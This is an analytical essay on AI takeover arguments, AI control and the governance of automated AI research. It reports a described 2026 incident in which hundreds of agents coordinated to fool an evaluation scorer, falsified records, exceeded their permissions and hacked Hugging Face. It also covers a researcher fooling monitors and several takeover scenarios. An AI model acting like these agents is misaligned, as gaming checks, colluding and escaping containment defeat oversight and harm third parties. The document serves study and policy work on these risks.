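Carlsmith writes in his report that he puts less emphasis than some on rapid jumps in ability, on AI improving itself and on one actor coming to dominate the world. None of his premises requires an intelligence explosion, so his argument does not depend on one. But his first premise requires more capable AI than Karnofsky's does. AI that is better than the best humans at persuasion or military strategy is beyond roughly human level in those skills, even if it is ordinary at everything else. If AI stopped at the level of a competent professional,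 the first premise would be false as written. One could repair the argument by supposing that a large number of systems makes up for the missing skill, since the fifth premise concerns what many systems achieve together. The repaired version requires Karnofsky's population of AI systems to be large enough and to work toward the same ends.

### Bodies and rivals

In reply to the common objection that AI systems have no bodies, Karnofsky argues that they could recruit people, make money and operate robots or military equipment remotely. Their main problem would be finding somewhere to run where people couldn't switch them off. Human allies could own the property and rent the servers to avoid raising suspicion. He also expects companies to make a takeover easier by putting AI in charge of vehicles, factories and perhaps weapons, because doing so is profitable. He thinks keeping AI rare might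 not help, because the world would then be full of unused computing power that a single escaped system could use to copy itself.

This is a good answer to the claim that software can't gain power, since people already take orders and payment from employers they have never met. It is less convincing about keeping power, because AI systems that had killed or driven away their human workers would need many capable robots to replace them. But AI systems could instead keep paying or threatening people to do physical work. The objection is therefore strongest today and weakens as companies automate more jobs.

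Another objection is that rival companies and governments would all have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky answers that this balance does not help if the AI systems have more in common with one another than with people. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of all AI systems compared with that of humanity.

That reply works only if the fourth step is true, and that step is hardest to believe when the systems come from different developers. Copies of one model share any flaws its training produced, but a rival company's model was trained differently, and its owner would probably reward it for exposing a competitor's misbehaving AI. A balance of power between developers could therefore protect people from one company's misaligned model, though not customers who have put that model in charge of their own systems.

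### Whether the copies would work together

Karnofsky says little about how AI systems would coordinate, except that they would have many options, such as emailing each other. But they would also need to trust each other, and an AI system that proposes a rebellion by email can't tell whether the reply comes from a willing partner or from a company investigator posing as one. Anything that helps AI systems verify each other's intentions might also help people verify those intentions and catch AI systems that conspire.

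Evidence on this was almost entirely theoretical until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents thought and did. OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR did not see it beforehand or check its claims.

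OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises can't be solved in the intended way, so many agents had tasks they couldn't solve that way. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents left a request for help where others could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

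They also organised themselves. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time left, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. Of the 30 agents METR sampled, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents assigned owners to projects and let each other veto risky steps. At least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message, although one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking it. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise, because the results would help the others.

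This is strong evidence that copies of a model can find each other and cooperate in the hundreds, even when their developer intends to keep them apart. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began to spread, more than 90% soon joined in. An agent that had never dealt with the others often started helping within minutes of finding them, with little sign of the mistrust that sceptics expect. But METR also saw conflicts and duplicated effort, and by 13 July the agents had not reached their overall goal.

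Three features of the incident limit what it can show about Karnofsky's fourth step. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single experimental model and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, also made by OpenAI, so the incident provides little evidence about cooperation between rival companies' models. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain their eagerness. The agents also made no serious effort to hide their conversation from people. Investigators could later read almost all of it, which supports the idea that a channel between AI systems is also a source of evidence for people, although nobody used that evidence in time to prevent the attack.

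### What the agents wanted

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the answer the wrong way. Most of their joint work, including the attack on Hugging Face, aimed at learning how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

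METR had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The tools found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of their analysis, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

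Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another blocked a plan to email a researcher for access to data, objecting that this would manipulate a real person. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found no case in which an agent tried to tell a human what was going on. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Even their attempts to falsify their own records were meant to deceive the scorer.

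So the incident supports only part of the fourth step. The agents worked together and ignored limits they understood, but they didn't work together against people to gain lasting power. When Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out, one of them assumed the server was overloaded and decided to wait. A system trying to take over would probably have been more suspicious.

A goal as trivial as this one can still cause a takeover if the systems pursuing it are numerous enough and treat people as obstacles. The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own results for the group is also hard to explain if each was just trying too hard to pass its own test. It looks more like they had a shared aim that outlasted individual agents.

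### Whether they could have kept going

Karnofsky's third step needs misaligned copies to survive long enough to multiply. Before the incident, METR had examined how close AI agents were to doing that. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how hard one would be to stop.

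On means, the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the agents as much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A takeover would test those skills more severely than most software projects do. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

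The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring caught many cases of bad behaviour, though its quality varied. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But current models do their hardest thinking in written notes that a company can read. If Anthropic had been able to monitor the researcher's notes in the same way, it would have caught the attempt almost at once.

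METR concluded that agents in February and March could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. That counts against an imminent takeover by systems of that ability, because the copies would need to do both. But METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

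The conclusion rests on a pilot study with weak safeguards for its independence. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove private information from the report. METR also acknowledges that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

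The Hugging Face attack four months later involved far more cooperation than a small rogue deployment would need. But OpenAI had started the agents itself, and nothing in the period METR studied tested whether they could survive a determined shutdown. Most of them stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. According to OpenAI, agents kept breaking into parts of its own systems after 13 July, the end of the period METR studied.

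### Whether a warning would help

Many people expect AI systems to give themselves away before they are strong enough to win. Karnofsky agrees that there would probably be warning signs, such as AI systems caught stealing or lying, but he doubts that these would persuade the world to stop using AI. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which a discontented population can stay mostly quiet for years and then start fighting quickly once enough people think they can win.

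The analogy assumes that AI systems are already waiting for an opportunity, and it leaves out the rebellions that governments detect and suppress. OpenAI's response to the warnings it had is a better test of his reply. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to an internal system, and on 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, dealt with the weakness that had allowed the administrator access, and switched to a clean copy of the software, which also erased the agents' messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the following afternoon agents were communicating again, and three days after that they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

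OpenAI noticed a warning and acted on it within days, but it fixed a piece of software and did not change the agents' behaviour. The attack itself led to a much larger response, which included withdrawing the experimental model and later pausing training. Karnofsky's pessimism seems right about minor incidents and too strong about public ones, but a patient, scheming AI would try to avoid causing a public incident.

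Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed afterwards than before. Six months earlier, a typical incident involved one agent cheating on one test. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the July attack feels, by comparison, "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and she fears there may be no clearer warning. The agents weren't trying very hard to be secretive, but she thinks they easily could have been if they had cared about fooling people as much as fooling the scorer. She expects that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company.

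From there, she suggests, the agents could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As staff handed over more of their work, the group could gain control of the company and of the AI the company built next. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on that AI. One reader replied that most routes to an AI takeover, such as a robot uprising or weapons far beyond today's, would not be available so soon. Another took her to mean that only the hidden deployment might happen within six months, with a takeover coming later. That reading fits her account better.

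Her "50%" is an impression, not a measurement, and it is hard to say what half of a takeover would be. Her scenario also mixes both kinds of argument. Agents like those of July might manage the first step once they were better at hiding, even if they were not much more capable than skilled people overall. The later steps depend on "ever-more-capable" models joining the group. If AI stopped improving at human level, the agents could still spread as companies came to depend on them, but the people looking for them would face systems no cleverer than themselves.

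## Slowing and governing automated AI research

Anyone who accepts the fast-climb argument has a strong reason to act before the climb starts. In the explosion described earlier, the first two years' worth of AI progress takes one year, and each further two years' worth takes half as long as the last. If a government recognises the pattern at the end of the first year and needs nine months to pass and enforce a limit, AI will advance by another four years' worth in that time, compared with nine months' worth at the old pace. The next two years' worth will then take only six weeks.

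Legislation is slow, and Chan and colleagues expect that people may also have little or no oversight of the research once AI runs it. Officials might then have to rely on the systems they are trying to judge. Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one. A company or country that expects to win has less reason to accept limits, so agreement is probably easier while nobody knows who will be ahead.

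Acting early is difficult because nobody knows when an intelligence explosion will start, and a slowdown that begins years too soon gives up a lot for little benefit. But governments can start developing the legal powers and inspection technology needed to slow AI research, which takes years, and wait for evidence before deciding to use them. People who favour slowing AI research mostly agree on this but disagree about how much evidence to wait for.

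### Finding out how much research AI does

Governments need information about automated AI research before they can limit it. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, suggests more detailed measures, including how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, how often people review each kind of task, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. The last measure matters because an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company while its products seemed to improve at the usual rate.

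US law requires little of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models that companies use internally, but neither has requirements specific to automated research. According to IFP, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies. Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would go further. The FRONTIER Act would give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents involving frontier models, including internal ones. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report if an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research.

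Even honest reports can mislead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to staff surveys like the one Anthropic used. In August, Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Measures can also become less reliable once rewards or rules depend on them. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines of code, so they have little reason to inflate the count, but a law that restricted companies above a certain count would give those companies a reason to lower it.

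Companies also can't report what their own staff don't know. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over the work. It also recommends tools to detect when internal AI agents seriously misuse computing power. If an agent diverted chips to its own project, the company would unknowingly report wrong figures.

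### A speed limit

A speed limit would cap how fast AI capabilities grow, whether humans or AI systems do the research. A regulator could set the limit in points per year on a capability index and test each company's best internal models several times a year.

Pace is hard to measure accurately over short periods. If the law had limited companies to twice the old pace, METR's range of estimates would have put Anthropic anywhere from comfortably within the limit to far above it. The results also arrive after the company has trained the model, so to prevent a jump, a regulator would have to act on a forecast of what a training run will produce. Companies would know much more than the regulator about how to make such forecasts.

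A company could also set its own limit. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company work out how fast it could safely advance with its current safety processes and promise not to go faster. The promise would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. One cautious company could probably accept those terms, but if several did, each might decide that another was less cautious, and no limit would apply to any of them. Someone outside the companies would therefore have to judge which of them was being careless.

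Company policies on research acceleration currently work differently. Anthropic's policy calls for better security and closer monitoring once the company crosses its threshold, which Cotra thinks it already has. These may be the right precautions, but they don't slow the research.

Supporters of a speed limit can also disagree widely about how much progress it should allow. IFP suggests that a limit could prevent daily jumps like the one at Mythos while still allowing much faster progress than today's. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo wants something closer to the historical pace. Progress at ten times the historical pace might satisfy IFP, but not people who doubt that safety research could keep up.

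### Approving and stopping experiments

Governments could also oversee particular experiments. Chan and colleagues recommend monitoring high-stakes AI research, building the option to shut experiments down, and requiring secure environments, such as networks with no outside connection. A training run in which one model designs and trains its successor is an obvious candidate for prior approval. A safety team or a government inspector would review the plan and could stop the run.

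*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that it is still unclear what would count as meaningful human approval. A reviewer can read three proposals a week, but if AI sends her three thousand, she will have to approve them in batches or have another AI read them. A company could also divide a risky project into experiments that are each too small to need approval. When a run has already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, its managers will have a strong incentive to treat a warning as a false alarm.

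### Limits on research compute

Limits on AI research could target computing power, since chips are easier to count than ideas or experiments. One near-term policy on Kokotajlo's list would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development. This would be a large change, since IFP says that leading companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve the public.

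A limit of this kind acts directly on the feedback loop, because fixing experiment compute was enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown in the growth model. But researchers may learn to do more with the chips they have. IFP reports that training compute efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that had to cut the share of its chips used for research from 60% to 20% could make up the loss in about six months. In practice it would take longer, because the gains come partly from experiments that the limit would prevent. A fixed percentage also allows research compute to grow whenever the company buys more chips.

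A regulator would need to know what the chips are used for as well as who owns them. An AI model uses chips in much the same way whether it writes code for a customer or for the company's own research team, so a company could hide some of its research among its customers' work.

### Checking on a rival country

A government can inspect companies at home and take them to court, but it needs other methods to check whether a foreign rival is keeping an agreement. IFP describes devices that infer what kind of work a data centre's chips are doing from its power use, and chips that can produce secure evidence of how their owners have used them. An inspector could also rerun a small sample of the work to see whether the results match what the rival declared. Or a trusted AI system could examine confidential records and report only whether the rival has broken the agreement, after which its memory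 would be wiped.

IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on technology to verify AI agreements, and says none of it is mature. Two governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. To speed up the work, IFP proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters of chips under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated.

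Kokotajlo is more optimistic. According to 80,000 Hours, he argues that about 99% of the computing power that matters sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The initial equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. He and IFP disagree less than it first appears, because much of the technology IFP wants is meant to protect secrets during an inspection, and Kokotajlo's plan would make companies publish most of those secrets. Publishing them would make inspection easier but the agreement harder to negotiate.

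Hidden data centres would remain a risk under either approach. Intelligence agencies would have to look for them in satellite images and chip sales records. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with projects run openly.

### A full stop

A full stop would forbid companies from training more capable AI, or from going beyond a set level of capability. It is simpler to check than a speed limit because inspectors only have to establish whether a forbidden training run is taking place, not calculate how fast anyone is improving.

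A full stop may be harder to maintain. Kokotajlo's reply about secret projects depends on open projects continuing to advance, and under a full stop a secret project would eventually overtake them. Many people in the industry also doubt that a stop can last. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a "collective fatalism", a belief that somebody will sooner or later invent any technology that is possible. If that is true, an indefinite pause won't work, and the most people can do is slow development enough to get safeguards ready. But societies can delay a technology for a long time without forbidding it forever, and a delay of ten years could matter.

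Some proposals are hard to classify. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) supports a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit AI self-improvement now and keep the limit in place until research has made it safe. The limit would last for decades if the research took that long. Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

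### Three programmes

Chan and colleagues' paper, IFP's report and *AI 2040: Plan A* combine these measures differently. Kokotajlo and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published Plan A in July 2026.

| | Chan and colleagues | Plan A | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to slow down | If needed, with the means ready in advance | Before an explosion, by agreement between the US and China | If automated research crosses agreed danger thresholds |
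| What companies disclose | Key indicators, with auditors inside the companies | Almost everything except model weights | Research data voluntarily; risk management by law |
| What happens to chips | Shutdown options and isolated sites for risky research | Numbers keep growing, under rules that let a rival destroy new ones | Some move from risky research to customers and safety work |
| Role of China | Partner in agreements to slow down if needed | Equal partner from the start | Partner in joint guidelines, while the US extends its lead |

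Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the GovAI paper with others, including academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Besides measures that slow research, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion that happens anyway. They recommend emergency plans for cyberattacks, mass unemployment and loss of control. They also want governments to clarify how deterrence applies, since one country might attack another just because it expected the other to gain a decisive lead. The paper offers the widest choice of measures, but its summary does not define how fast is too fast, the decision that would cause most argument.

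Plan A does make that decision. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a story, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans fall apart once someone works through them year by year, and the team wrote the story partly to find such problems in its own plan. The plan has four principles:

1. Buy time by forbidding rapid intelligence explosions.
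2. Make companies publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing, while customers' conversations stay private.
3. Spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries reach similar levels.
4. Keep progress reversible, so that a broken agreement doesn't leave everyone better equipped to race than before.

Much of the benefit comes from the second principle. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* summarises the appeal of transparency in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Outside researchers could identify dangerous methods, rival companies could catch up, and governments could check compliance more easily. But anyone could read the published research, including a secret project, and nobody could make it secret again.

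In the story, AI companies and countries stop in the mid-2030s at systems that outperform top human experts and wait while researchers work on alignment. They can wait indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. 80,000 Hours reports that the team behind the plan gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to making everyone play Russian roulette but still thinks it is better than the alternatives.

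IFP wants policies that would be worthwhile even if explosive progress never came. It says near-term measures should target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, and should cost little or bring clear benefits even if research automation proves unlikely. They should avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, punishing cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that someone could misuse. IFP's 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

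If automated research crossed a danger threshold, IFP would have governments encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest work to serving customers, developing new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. This is an attractive way to slow down because companies could keep earning money from their chips. But nobody has set the thresholds yet. IFP wants CAISI to develop non-binding guidelines for them, so companies and officials would still have to reach the hardest agreement under pressure.

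Kokotajlo has since moved a little towards IFP's order of events. He regrets that nothing important happens in the story until the US and China reach a deal. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because domestic rules are easier to pass and would make a deal more likely.

### What companies and governments have promised

In the summer of 2026, the idea of pacing AI development spread from think tanks to company statements. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The list of signatories Clark reprinted includes the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. IFP objects that the statement doesn't justify its main claims and is vague enough to cover many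 policies. Kokotajlo was more encouraged, because he thinks the companies had basically planned to race until then.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slowing the improvement of the best models. Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also proposed letting inspectors work inside their companies. Later that month several heads of state issued a joint call to manage the risks of AI internationally. Brakel welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies can't manage these risks alone, but warned governments not to protect the companies from legal liability in return.

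None of these statements sets a speed or a penalty. The White House accord on AI is also voluntary, so a company could sign it and later back out. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is at the other extreme. Most of the measures that the three programmes recommend fall between an unenforceable promise and a ban, and they depend on laws and technology that mostly don't exist yet.

### Whether rivals would stop

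Martin describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that they all slowed down, but none wants to slow down alone while the others take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the September statements. A law that applied to every US company would remove much of this problem within the US.

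A US slowdown wouldn't bind China, whose best models IFP estimates are about eight months behind American ones. IFP would respond by lengthening that lead, which it thinks stricter controls on chips and on the copying of American models could extend to more than two years in the best case. American companies could then use some of the lead to work on safety. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China as well. Both responses are plausible for a slowdown of months, but over ten years a determined rival would probably catch up, which is why Plan A depends on an agreement.

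Whether such an agreement could last depends on how each side views the danger. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if each side believes that an explosion would probably end with its own AI out of control, it has no reason to race while the other holds back. Kokotajlo argues in the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI differs from nuclear weapons in this way, because a country's own arsenal is very unlikely to turn on it. He has in mind something like the cooperation between the US and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when officials planned together constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. But those countries already agreed on who the enemy was, whereas American and Chinese leaders would first have to be convinced that the misalignment step of the fast-climb argument is probably true.

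### Chips that pile up during a pause

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that an agreement to slow AI research could be worse than none if it broke down, because companies could keep building data centres in the meantime. Under Plan A, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement failed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast as it would have been without the added computing power. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

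Nobody can know whether that fivefold estimate holds across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, but the danger remains even if the estimate is far too high. The danger may be greatest if scarce chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because the pause would then create the conditions for one.

Plan A's fourth principle is meant to deal with this. The US would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded permission from the rival country to keep running. If one country broke the agreement, the other could destroy the violator's new chips without attacking its territory. Forethought doubts that anyone could detect a violation and respond within days, especially if the cheating country had millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the inspections.

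Forethought also doubts that the victim would want to respond. Fear of retaliation discourages countries from using nuclear weapons, but under Plan A it would also discourage them from enforcing the agreement, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from rebuilding, and by then these could make up most of the economy. A threat to do that much damage does not seem credible unless both governments were sure that the alternative was losing control to AI.

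Forethought leans towards instead starting with a ban on new chips and chip factories, while letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, but nobody would want to destroy chips that were earning money. However, better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't read. This option would also need something close to the ban on data centres that IFP regards as a panicked overreaction.

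### What a delay would cost

AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, so delaying it could lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 600 million deaths, equal to roughly 7.5% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 7.5 percentage points. The real threshold is probably lower, because no technology would end all deaths at once, and it is much lower still if future generations count. But someone who puts the total risk of takeover at 2% could reasonably reject a ten-year delay based on these numbers.

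People could also keep using existing AI during a slowdown in frontier research. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at its present level would change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. In Plan A, the economy grows by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s. That figure comes from the plan's supporters, who assume that robots and factories multiply very quickly. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that companies have yet to put existing models to most of their possible uses.

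### If human-level systems are enough

These programmes lose much of their value if the human-level argument is right. A speed limit or a cap on capability may prevent superintelligence, but it still lets companies run as many roughly human-level systems as they can afford.

Some of the measures could increase the danger. If a company cut the share of its chips used for research from 60% to 20%, the share left for customers would double from 40% to 80%, and it could run twice as many copies of its models. IFP's plan to move chips towards customers and new applications would have a similar effect. In Plan A, the number of expert-level AI systems doubles once or twice a year during the pause, and only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37. According to the human-level argument, a takeover becomes possible in roughly these conditions.

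Plan A expects protection to be needed at that stage. Its alignment strategy, according to 80,000 Hours, begins with strong AI control, in which separately trained AI systems monitor one another and teams of testers keep attacking the defences. Reports on what AI does inside companies would help under either argument, and so would the power to shut down an experiment. The extra time would help only if people used it to make their existing systems safe to run in such numbers.

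## Monitoring and containing AI systems that cannot be trusted

If the human-level argument is right, the danger begins when companies start running AI systems that could together take over, rather than when more capable systems arrive. The danger would probably begin inside a company, where new models run first.

Slower progress in AI wouldn't remove the danger and could prolong it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every year in which companies run large numbers of AI systems they cannot trust carries a 2% risk of takeover. The risk is about 4% over two years and about 18% over ten. Safeguards that halved the yearly risk would cut the ten-year risk to just under 10%. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore start by making existing systems safer to run.

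Karnofsky ties the danger more closely to speed. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2023), he says that without rapid change things would be "a lot less scary", and that he would be tempted to work on other problems if people could adapt to AI as it developed. His conclusion therefore passes the deletion test but loses some of its urgency. If AI copies took 20 years to multiply, governments could learn from failures, as they did with cars and aircraft. The case for acting now depends on how quickly companies could put millions of copies to work.

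### What control tries to guarantee

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that AI companies should ensure their AI systems cannot cause an unacceptably bad outcome, even if the systems deliberately try to defeat the companies' safety measures. The surest way to contain an AI system is not to run it, so it matters that *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* also mentions usefulness as a secondary aim.

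Monitoring and containing AI is similar to how a bank guards against theft by its staff. The bank tries to hire honest people, much as alignment research tries to produce trustworthy AI. It also limits how much each cashier can withdraw and checks the accounts every evening, so it can survive a thief it hasn't identified. These precautions don't make the thief honest, and the bank would be in much more danger if it promoted him to director.

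Redwood Research thinks that, for the first AI systems useful enough to transform society, companies could meet its standard without a fundamental research breakthrough. This is plausible while the systems are near human level, because developers decide what a system can access and, unlike employers with their staff, can test it in thousands of invented situations and often read its reasoning. People can also still follow most of the system's work if they take the time.

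Monitors are also more likely to catch a takeover attempt that takes more steps. If they have a 5% chance of catching each step, and the checks are independent, an attempt with 50 steps escapes notice only about 8% of the time, while one with a single step escapes 95% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, because a monitor may repeatedly miss the same thing, so the chance of escaping notice over 50 steps could be higher than 8%. Even so, control is most promising against large, lengthy conspiracies like the one in Karnofsky's argument, though companies may not pay for it.

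### Limits on access and numbers

Companies can start by giving AI agents less access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force whether or not a task needs them. It also isolated untrusted code more strictly and removed potentially vulnerable shared services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

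How much access people will give AI depends on how much work they want from it. In Kolter and Shlegeris's *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), Shlegeris described an agent he had built that needed him to press a key before it ran each command. He said the obvious next step was to make it more autonomous, and he thought it would be very annoying to do all his work with AI that had no more access than a barely trusted contractor. Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher on OpenAI's board, replied that the agent had no access to its own weights and that this had hardly inconvenienced Shlegeris. They could both be right, because keeping an agent away from its own weights barely limits its usefulness and makes it harder for the agent to copy itself, whereas checking every command would remove much of the benefit of using AI.

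The hardest choices come when a model leaves training and staff start using it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that OpenAI employees can then give the model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain access. This approach is practical, but it is worrying if models might scheme. A company may give a model more access because it passed alignment tests, which a scheming model would also try to pass.

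The human-level argument also supports limits on how many agents run without supervision, because human-level systems are dangerous due to their numbers. OpenAI's measures concern what each agent can do more than how many there are. Suppose a company ran 20 million agents and its monitors referred one in a thousand to a person each day. If each reviewer could handle 50 cases a day, the company would need 400 reviewers for the 20,000 daily cases. If the monitors referred one in a hundred, it would need 4,000 reviewers.

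A regulator could limit the number of agents a company runs to what its reviewers could handle. The limit would be expensive for companies, which earn money by running more agents, and it would give them a reason to make their monitors less sensitive. So someone outside the company would have to check the monitors as well as count the agents.

### Isolation, monitoring and response

Companies usually train and test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep mistakes from affecting anything outside. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, so it can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

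Even so, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. In September another model reached the internet during training because OpenAI had misconfigured part of its network. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The failure was small, but a company with thousands of computers will always have some misconfigured settings, and it can't count on finding them all before a model does.

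Monitoring should catch what isolation misses. Automated systems examine what an agent does, along with any reasoning they can read, and refer the most suspicious cases to people. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. A rival with the same chips and no monitoring could therefore run about 20% more copies of its models.

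OpenAI's results so far are encouraging. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed its records of the July attack through the new system, it raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

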